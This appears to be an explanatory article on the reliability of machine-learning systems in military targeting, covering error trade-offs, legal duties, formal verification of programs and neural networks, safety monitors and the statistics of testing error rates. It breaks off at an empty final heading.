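# Reliability of learned decision systems in military use: error rates, opacity and accountability

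## What learned decision systems do in military use

Learned decision systems are programs whose outputs depend on parameters, which are numbers fitted to data during training, and not only on rules that a programmer wrote. A model may have thousands to billions of parameters. Armed forces use these systems to find vehicles in drone video, to rank people and buildings as possible targets and, in some weapons, to choose what to strike. All of them make errors, at a rate that testers can estimate but nobody can determine by inspecting the program.

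*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military software that helps people make decisions back to the 1970s, when it relied on decision trees, chains of questions that specialists worked out by hand. Developers have since moved towards training models, which means adjusting them until their outputs fit a large set of examples.

### From labelled images to a decision

To train a model to tell military from civilian vehicles in aerial photographs, people first collect photographs and label each one "military" or "civilian", which is slow work. For Project Maven, a US programme described below, labellers had finished 150,000 images by the end of 2017, and the training set later grew to at least 4 million.

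A photograph enters the model as a grid of numbers. The model combines them with its parameters through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means "military". Before training, the parameters are random and the score is useless. Training software compares the score with the photograph's label and computes a penalty, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score the model gave the correct answer. If the photograph shows a tank, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of −ln 0.9, about 0.11, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of −ln 0.1, about 2.30, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The software then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of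 photographs.

The parameters come to encode whatever pattern separated the two labels in those photographs, without anyone specifying what a tank looks like. That pattern may be the shape of a turret or the kind of ground the tanks happened to stand on.

Someone has to set a threshold to turn scores into decisions. The software then marks every vehicle that scores at or above it as military. Four outcomes are possible. A hit is a military vehicle that the system marks, and a miss is a military vehicle that it leaves unmarked. A false alarm is a civilian vehicle that it marks, and a correct rejection is a civilian vehicle that it leaves unmarked. The miss rate is the share of military vehicles that the system leaves unmarked, and the false alarm rate is the share of civilian vehicles that it marks. The table uses invented figures for one model and 1,000 photographs, of which 200 show military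 vehicles and 800 civilian ones.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 194 | 6 | 120 | 680 | 3% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 760 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 150 | 50 | 8 | 792 | 25% | 1% |

The parameters are the same in every row. Raising the threshold can only remove marks, so false alarms fall and misses rise. Lowering it does the reverse. Developers need a better model or better images to reduce both at once.

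A single accuracy figure does not show this trade between false alarms and misses. The imaginary system is right about 940 photographs in 1,000 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 942 at 0.8, but the stricter setting produces a fifth as many false alarms and two and a half times as many misses. Which setting is better depends on how the marks are used. An analyst who will check every marked vehicle can tolerate many false alarms in order to miss few missile launchers. If a mark leads quickly to a strike, each false alarm may lead to an attack on somebody's lorry with the driver in it. Training cannot settle this choice. The people who set the threshold make it, whether or not they think of it in those terms. People make the same choice with software that ranks instead of labelling when they decide how far down the list to go.

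### Aids for analysts and systems that nominate targets

Wood and colleagues distinguish between software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and weapons that select targets themselves. The same classifier could be used in any of the three and make the same mistakes at the same rate, but the number of steps between a mistake and an explosion would differ.

Recognition aids, the systems furthest removed from the strike, search video, photographs or intercepted speech for material that may interest an analyst. Wood and colleagues describe an audio system that the US company Primer markets as able to pick out Russian speech, translate it and condense it into short points. They also describe the face-recognition service that Clearview AI, another US company, offered to Ukraine, which was built on billions of photographs scraped from the internet. A face matcher may confuse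 two people, while a speech model may flag a harmless local idiom as suspicious. Most public information about these products comes from the firms that sell them, so it is poor evidence of how well they work, though fair evidence that they exist. Even the exact uses of Clearview's service in Ukraine are unspecified.

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. Israel's Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, using drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data, while Lavender ranks people. Information about Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence personnel. Israel does not deny having such tools, but it maintains that a human operator must approve every lethal action and has played down the software as something close to a spreadsheet. There is therefore good evidence that these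 systems exist, and the dispute is over how soldiers used them.

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, developed by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video. The system combines satellite images, radar, infrared, intercepted communications and other feeds on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Yellow boxes on the screen outline possible targets, and blue boxes outline friendly forces and places on the no-strike list. In the Target Workbench, operators approve or reject targets, rank them by priority and send them to weapons. Another tool recommends which aircraft and munitions to assign. NATO bought its own version of the system in 2025.

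US forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. Central Command confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools there and stressed that humans made the final targeting decisions. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested, located and prioritised targets in the campaign, which struck more than 1,000 in its first 24 hours. That figure does not show how many of those targets the software proposed first.

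By then the chain also included large language models. Developers train these models by the same method of adjusting parameters to reduce a loss, but the models learn to predict the next piece of a text and produce free-form prose. Vendors offer them for preparing briefings, drafting reports and answering questions in plain English. Maven had incorporated such models by March 2025, and during the Iran war it ran on Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in dispute over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other matters. The Pentagon has since turned to other suppliers.

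Errors in prose are harder to count than wrong labels, because there is no single score and no threshold to adjust. CNN reported in September 2026 on an intelligence report that US Special Operations Command had written partly with AI. It contained a false claim that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation against the ship when further checks exposed the mistake.

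### Weapons that select their own targets

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the United States' policy on autonomy in weapon systems, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", as quoted by DefenseScoop (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator". The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The text may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive.

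This definition doesn't require machine learning, and many of the weapons that fit it are old. The encyclopaedia entry *Warfare* (2026) lists sentry guns, the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, all of which can act faster than a supervising human could react. Israel's Harpy drone has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found that the US military had deployed weapons that automate every step from detection to engagement (CNAS 2021, which predates the latest drones). Iron Dome detects an object by radar and uses measurements such as its direction and speed to determine whether it is a viable target. Engineers can write out a test of that kind in full, and an investigator can read it afterwards. The newer development is the use of a learned classifier to select targets where no short written rule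 would work, such as in telling an army lorry from a farmer's.

Evidence that forces have used learned systems in this role is thinner. Wreckage can show what a drone was capable of, but seldom which mode its crew had switched on. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and then flies into its target. Just Security adds that it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Ukraine is Russia's enemy, but it has a practical interest in understanding the weapon. The Turkish Kargu-2 is a more contested case. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and states that a human operator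 carries out its strike missions.

Just Security interprets current US policy as not authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapon and knows of no report that one is in use, though it notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. The directive requires senior review of such weapons but does not ban them, so the main evidence that none is in use is the absence of reports. In June 2026 a Pentagon official stated that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. This is consistent with the existence of Phalanx only if a gun that follows written rules does not count as AI. The same report describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April, that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor.

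Many systems fall between the clear cases because the same hardware can run with more or less human control. Altius drones from the US company Anduril can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the radio link. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a target without its operator in an emergency, using a model trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these frames would make less than ten hours of film, and they doubt that this is enough. Running time is a crude measure, since well-chosen stills contain far more variety than continuous film. Whether the training data is adequate depends on how many kinds of vehicle, terrain and weather the frames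 cover, which the advertised number does not show.

Even a semi-autonomous weapon may leave much of the targeting to its classifier. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a specific formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for the individual tanks, a person has chosen the group, but software decides which objects belong to it. A false alarm at that stage destroys the wrong vehicle, as it would with a weapon that everyone calls autonomous.

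Outsiders cannot easily tell how many systems of these kinds are close to use. The Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets automatically. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to generalise from.

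### What the law requires of an attack

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, applies to an attack whether or not software was involved. One of its rules, distinction, requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. A classifier's label is relevant to this duty but does not establish that a person is a lawful target, because a label such as "man with rifle" only describes an image. The man may be a farmer, a policeman or a soldier trying to surrender.

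The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if commanders expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They cannot judge this from a target label alone, even a perfectly accurate one, because the label does not show who else is nearby.

The law requires precautions in attack, both beforehand and while the attack is under way. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if the target turns out not to be a military one. *Warfare* records continuing disagreement over whether machines can meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality. For the systems now in use, much depends on facts that a legal rule cannot supply: how often a learned decision system errs under the conditions in which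 a force uses it, whether anyone can tell why it erred, and who answers for the result.

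## What can be proved about ordinary software and about a neural network

Testing can only estimate how often a program fails, but engineers can prove that some programs never fail in a particular way. They use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is an exact statement of what the program must do. Engineers have verified a small amount of ordinary software and some neural networks, but the properties they can prove about an image classifier are narrow and do not include whether its labels are right.

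### How a proof of an ordinary program works

Suppose a naval gun must never turn more than 60 degrees to either side, because beyond that it could hit its own ship. The specification requires the program to output an angle between −60 and 60 for every angle an operator commands, and to output the command unchanged if it is already in that range. A programmer writes three instructions: if the command is above 60, output 60; if it is below −60, output −60; otherwise, output the command.

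The proof checks each case. If the command is above 60, the output is 60, and if it is below −60, the output is −60. Both outputs are in the range. Otherwise the command is already in the range, and the program passes it on. These are the only possible cases, so the program meets its specification for every command. A tester would have to try every input to be equally certain. If the command is a 64-bit whole number, it has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

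The proof covers the program as the programmer wrote it, but the gun's computer runs machine instructions that another program, the compiler, produced from that text. The compiler or the processor may have a fault. The specification may also be wrong. If the ship's mast stands at 45 degrees and the specification does not exclude that angle, the gun can still hit the mast even though the proof is valid.

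The best-known proof of a program in practical use concerns seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides what each program may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed the main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and software checked every step. The work took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. The proof established that the C code never does anything its specification forbids, which rules out entire classes of faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Testing had found 16 faults in the C code before the proof began, and the team found another 144 during the proof.

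Klein's team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors, so that it no longer depended on the compiler, though it still depended on the hardware. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Boeing engineers put the seL4 kernel on an unmanned helicopter. Hired attackers who controlled one part of the helicopter's computer could not use that part to disrupt the flight software.

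Most military software is tested rather than proved correct. The seL4 proof needed more than 20 lines for each line of C. At the same ratio, a proof for the F-35 fighter's roughly 8 million lines of code would run to more than 180 million lines. A proof also needs a settled specification, which defence programmes have often lacked. In the early 1990s, *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, a review by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that ill-defined and changing requirements were a recurring problem, and that testers had used inaccurate models and left out tests of whole systems working together. The review is too old to show how the Pentagon works now, but nobody can prove or properly test a program against requirements that keep changing.

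### A fatal fault in written code

Software that people wrote line by line can also fail with fatal results. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the weapons control computer, where an error in the tracking calculation grew the longer the system ran. By the time of the attack the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

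The fault was in how the computer converted time. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as one third does in decimal, and the program cut it short to fit a 24-bit register. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the calculated time was about 0.34 seconds too low. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. Johnston (2020), in *Case Study*, puts the resulting distance error at 687 metres and says the system therefore classed the missile as a spurious track and did not fire.

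Once engineers had found the faulty calculation, they could rewrite it without changing the rest of the program. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that a tape with the corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the missile struck, but the battery received it only after the strike.

Formal verification might have caught this fault, depending on the specification. If the specification had required accurate tracking over 100 hours of continuous running, the proof would have failed and shown where. But the Army had not expected crews to run a battery for that long, and if the specification had covered only a few hours, the proof would have succeeded and the program would still have missed the Scud.

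A learned classifier has no equivalent of the 0.1 that engineers can find and replace. If it labels a lorry as a tank, the error comes from the combined effect of thousands or millions of parameters, each of which also affects the labels of other images. Developers can retrain the model with more pictures of lorries, but this changes many parameters and may cause errors on images the model previously labelled correctly.

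### Proving a label near one input

A network runs on ordinary code that multiplies, adds and compares numbers. Engineers could prove this code correct in the same sense as the gun program. The proof would establish that the computer correctly evaluates the formula defined by the network's parameters, but not that the formula distinguishes tanks from lorries.

Researchers who verify image classifiers therefore usually try to prove local robustness instead. A network is locally robust around an input, such as a photograph, if it gives the same label to every input within a small chosen distance. For photographs, this usually means every version in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a chosen amount. There are far too many such versions to test one by one.

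A network with two inputs is enough to show the method. Suppose it takes the numbers x1 and x2 and calculates:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

y = 2·h1 − h2

A positive score y means "not a target". At the input (1, 0), both h1 and h2 equal 1, so y = 2 − 1 = 1 and the label is "not a target". Now let each input move by up to 0.1, so that x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1. Then x1 − x2 lies between 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The sum x1 + x2 has the same limits, so h1 and h2 both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Combining the smallest h1 with the largest h2 gives a lower limit for y of 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4, and the opposite combination gives an upper limit of 2 × 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.6. Since y is always positive, this proves that the label is "not a target" for all of the infinitely many inputs in that square.

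This technique is called interval bound propagation. If each input may move by 0.2, h1 and h2 lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and the lower bound on y becomes 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2. The proof therefore fails, but the label may still be the same for every allowed input. The bound combines the smallest h1, which needs x1 = 0.8, with the largest h2, which needs x1 = 1.2, and x1 cannot have both values at once.

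A tighter method keeps track of how h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. Throughout this square both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 are positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes neither, and the score simplifies to 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = x1 − 3·x2. Its smallest value is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the label holds throughout the square.

| Permitted change in each input | Lower bound from intervals | True minimum of y | Result |
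|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Intervals prove the label |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | The label holds, but intervals cannot prove it |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | The score falls to zero at one corner |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | The label changes at (0.7, 0.3) |

Above 0.25, the property is false, so no method can prove it. One counterexample is the input (0.7, 0.3), where h1 is 0.4 and h2 is 1.0, so the score is −0.2 and the network outputs "target".

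Splitting the problem into cases also makes the proof work at 0.2. If the square is cut in half at x1 = 1, simple intervals give a lower bound of 0.2 in the half where x1 lies between 1.0 and 1.2, which is enough. In the other half they give exactly 0, which is too low. Cutting that half again at x1 = 0.9 gives two pieces with lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.2. The three pieces cover the whole square, so the label is proved without cleverer algebra, though with more calculations.

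In larger networks, tools use both methods. Many units output the larger of zero and a sum z that is positive for some permitted inputs and negative for others. The tool can bound each such unit's output with one straight line above and another below. If z lies between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. This keeps the algebra simple but adds slack, since at z = 0 the line gives 0.5 and the true value is 0. The tool can also treat positive and negative z as separate cases, which adds no slack. Each unit split this way can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds first and splitting only where the bounds are too loose, a strategy called branch and bound. They still run out of time on many problems without finding a proof or a counterexample.

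### What the 2026 competition measured

Since 2020 researchers have compared these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked thirteen in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers acknowledge research funding from the US Air Force and DARPA.

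Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The tools run on rented cloud computers of equal cost and get no bonus for speed. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances on 467 networks, which ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

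α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679.

The winning tool's 94% includes 1,182 counterexamples, instances where it showed that the network lacks the property. It proved the property in 1,982 instances, or 59% of the total. Nearly a third of all instances came from one set of tests on very small sentence classifiers. The winner settled every instance in that set and 91% of the rest. The competing teams vote on which sets enter the main track, and proposers often picked problems for their difficulty, so the percentage does not estimate how often a tool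 would succeed on classifiers in general. The table shows the winner's results on six of the sets.

| Set of instances | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
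| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, larger photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A larger network is not always harder to verify. The winning tool settled all 18 instances for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 undecided for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain operations that straight lines approximate poorly, and the easy instances had been removed from the transformer set. Some of the VGG-16 instances allow only a single pixel to change. Handling a network of that size is a technical achievement, but the results cover only 18 small neighbourhoods of inputs, which is far from verifying the classifier.

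In most of the image sets, the neighbourhoods are tiny. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Another set, MetaRoom, covers small movements of an indoor camera, and its examples include a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers in half a microsecond.

One set is closer to a military task because its network finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them. The network is a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and works on images only 52 pixels wide. The winner proved 66 of the set's 72 instances. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the object after a small change to the image, so a proof rules out certain misses. It does not rule out false alarms, because the detector could satisfy the property and still draw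 a box where there is no object.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Kaulen trained six networks this way for the 2026 competition and then ran the winning tool on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of all the test images, the tool also proved that no change of up to 2/255 in each colour value could alter the correct label. A similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the tool proved that 35.5% would keep the correct label under such changes. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on the same task. At least with these methods, a force that required such proofs would have to accept more wrong labels on unaltered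 pictures. The proofs also took a lot of computing time, and 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts reached the time limit.

The traffic-sign set shows that an accurate network may not be robust. Its best network labels 96% of German test images correctly. Yet across the set's three networks, the winning tool found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved robustness in any of them. An image that differs slightly from a correctly labelled one may still get a wrong label, whether the difference arises by chance or an enemy creates it.

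Verification tools can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, while Agate, an unfinished newcomer, gave 955, largely because of a late programming fault. Another entrant, SobolBox, may report that a property holds after a search by sampling, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. On the vision transformers, ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have been right, and nobody produced a counterexample. But the set's designers had mostly removed inputs with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose a tool that claims false proofs.

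Many tools also calculate as if the network used exact numbers, but the computer rounds them, as the Patriot's did. The organisers checked each counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary between two labels may differ in another environment. A military user would have to repeat the check on the weapon's own chip. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as the seL4 team's software did.

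### Why there is no specification of "civilian"

Faster tools will not remove a more basic obstacle, which the competition's collision-avoidance networks help to explain. ACAS Xu consists of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft whether and how to turn. Their five inputs are physical quantities: the distance to another aircraft, its direction and heading, and the speeds of both. The system's designers could therefore write requirements, such as that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a requirement covers a range of situations, including ones that nobody has recorded. In early work on these networks, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance, and in 47 of them the network did not meet the requirement.

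Even in this case there are only ten properties, and together they do not guarantee that the aircraft will not collide. But each is a requirement that an engineer can state without looking at the network.

An image classifier receives pixels, so a proof that it never labels a civilian as a target would need an exact statement of which arrangements of pixels show a civilian. Nobody can write that statement, because images of civilians vary without limit in posture, dress, lighting and the objects people carry. If someone did write a complete rule that a computer could apply to the pixels, the armed forces could use that rule instead of training a model.

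Whether a person or building is a lawful target also depends on facts outside the image, such as who is using the building that week. Two identical images can therefore have different correct answers, and no function of the pixels alone can get both right.

Local robustness avoids the problem by relying on a human label. A person labels one photograph, for example of a lorry, and the property requires the network to give the same label to nearly identical photographs. This is reasonable because changing the brightness by one step does not change what the photograph shows. A proof of local robustness protects against small sensor noise around that photograph, but it does not cover a different lorry or the same lorry from another angle.

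An operator might instead run the verification tool in the field on each new image. No person has yet labelled that image, so the tool could only show that the network's own label is stable. If the network has mistaken a lorry for a tank, the tool may prove that it makes the same mistake for every photograph within the chosen distance. A commander told that the label was "formally verified" could easily think it had been proved correct.

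Some researchers replace the missing description of pixels with a second network that generates images. In one set of instances from the 2026 competition, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to agree with the input distance for every combination of inputs within a small range. This describes a family of realistic scenes much better than a shift in pixel values does. The winning tool settled 20 of the 21 instances, 12 of them by finding counterexamples.

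The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, and the generator is itself a learned model whose fidelity nobody has proved. If it has never learned to produce images of a tractor under a tarpaulin, the proof does not cover that case. The approach also suits distance, which is a single measurable number, better than civilian status.

Verification can be more useful where a learned model controls movement. The competition includes networks that keep a simulated aircraft stable, using six inputs that describe its motion, and the property to be proved covers whole regions of possible states. A drone's flight controller could be a good candidate for this kind of proof, but its target classifier is not, because there is no definition of the right answer to check it against.

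### Verified limits around an unverified network

A neural network that has not been proved correct can still operate inside a system with other parts that have been. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make this case for driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They accept that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance and that nobody can prove the design of the learned software correct. But the cars also have safety subsystems with simple jobs, such as stopping the vehicle, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods.

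The equivalent in a weapon is a monitor, a small program between the network and the release mechanism. It might allow an attack only if the weapon is inside an area set by the commander, the time is before a set limit and the weapon has not used its permitted number of munitions. These conditions only compare numbers, so an engineer can specify them in a few lines and prove, much as with the gun, that the monitor never sends the release signal when any condition fails. A kernel such as seL4 could keep the network's code from altering the monitor when both run on one computer.

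Policy discussions already include limits of this kind. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or request further instructions. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed that states restrict the types of target such weapons may attack and the duration, area and scale of their use. Limits on area and time are unusually well suited to mathematical proof, though neither text requires one.

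A proved monitor would enforce its limits whatever the network outputs, even if an enemy has deceived the network. If the permitted area is a stretch of sea with no civilian ships, the monitor may provide most of the protection needed. If the area is a town and the limit is four munitions, the monitor restricts the network to four choices in that town during the permitted hours, but all four could be wrong because the monitor does not make any single choice more likely to be right.

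The guarantee also depends on the data that the monitor receives. The proof covers what the program does with a position and a time, but a false satellite signal can supply the wrong position, and the time can also be wrong, as it was at Dhahran. A designer can add a second source of position or program the weapon to hold fire when two sources disagree. Both measures reduce the risk, but the proof still assumes that the sensors are accurate.

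Limits on target type are harder to enforce. If the monitor relies on the network's label to check the type, the limit is only as reliable as the network, so the monitor needs an independent measurement to add any protection. A weapon that attacks radar transmitters, such as the Harpy, can check a signal's frequency and pulse pattern against specified values, and an engineer can prove that the check works. The proof would still not show that the radar belongs to the enemy or that nobody lives beside it.

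Trials outside the military suggest that monitors are practical but also show their limits. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, describes a robot arm meant to grasp debris in space. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, on matters such as collisions and grip force, and checked them partly by proof and partly with monitors while the system ran. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced, but some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. The report concludes that assurance of autonomous systems remains unresolved.

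A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop, and an attack drone can hold its fire, which protects people near a doubtful target. In air defence, failing to fire can be fatal, as it was at Dhahran in 1991. Patriot batteries made the opposite error in 2003, when they shot down friendly aircraft. A rule that blocks every doubtful launch protects people in aircraft but increases the risk to those under an incoming missile, and a proof cannot establish how to balance those risks.

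When developers retrain the network, the proof of the monitor's own rule still stands. But Zhao and colleagues point out that changing the learned part also changes the set of failures the safety subsystem has to tolerate, so the combined system's record before an update may be a poor guide to its safety afterwards. They are also cautious about the proofs. To decide how much confidence to place in a verified subsystem, they would ask what share of similar systems, also proved free of safety faults, turned out to be free of them after long use. Their method then combines that confidence with the results of statistical testing, the only source of evidence about how often the network errs inside its limits.

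## How testing bounds an error rate, and who decides that it is low enough

Testers can count a network's errors even if they cannot prove that it is correct. With enough trials, they can show, to a stated degree of confidence, that the true error rate is below a chosen limit, although they cannot determine the exact rate. Someone has to choose that limit. American and British rules require testing and senior approval of military AI but do not specify a maximum error rate.

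### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a force wants evidence that a classifier labels fewer than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles as military. Testers show it n pictures of civilian vehicles, and each picture is one trial. Let p be the probability that the classifier fails a trial by labelling the vehicle as military. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in another, the classifier succeeds in all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

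A classifier that fails 1 time in 100 has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A clean run of 100 is therefore weak evidence. Testers commonly want the chance of such a lucky pass to be no more than 5%, so they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. For a limit of 1 in 100, the exact answer is 299.

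If the classifier fails once, the testers have to count the chance that a bad classifier produces either no failures or exactly one. That chance is

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

and keeping it at or below 5% takes about 4.7/p trials. Two failures raise the requirement to about 6.3/p.

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
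| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Testers must choose a column of the table before they start. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one failure and carry on to 473, where the table allows one failure. A classifier that fails exactly 1 time in 100 can then pass with no failures in 299 trials or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. A strict test also rejects some good systems. A classifier that fails only 1 time in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

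Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that "95% confidence" usually means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the tested system has a 95% probability of being better than the limit, because that probability also depends on what share of the systems tested are bad. Suppose that of every 100 classifiers submitted, one never fails and 99 fail 1 time in 100. The good one gets through 299 trials without failing, and so do about five of the bad ones. A classifier that has passed therefore has only about a 17% chance of being the good one.

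Testers need separate trials for each error rate. Pictures of civilian vehicles can bound the false alarm rate, but bounding the miss rate requires pictures of military vehicles. An overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one kind of vehicle is high. To show a false alarm rate below 1 in 100 separately for ten kinds of civilian vehicle in four kinds of weather, testers need 299 trials without a false alarm in each of 40 combinations, or 11,960 in all. A computer can classify that many pictures quickly, but people take much longer to collect them and label them correctly, and no force could afford to fire 11,960 guided missiles as a test.

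### Claims that are out of reach of testing

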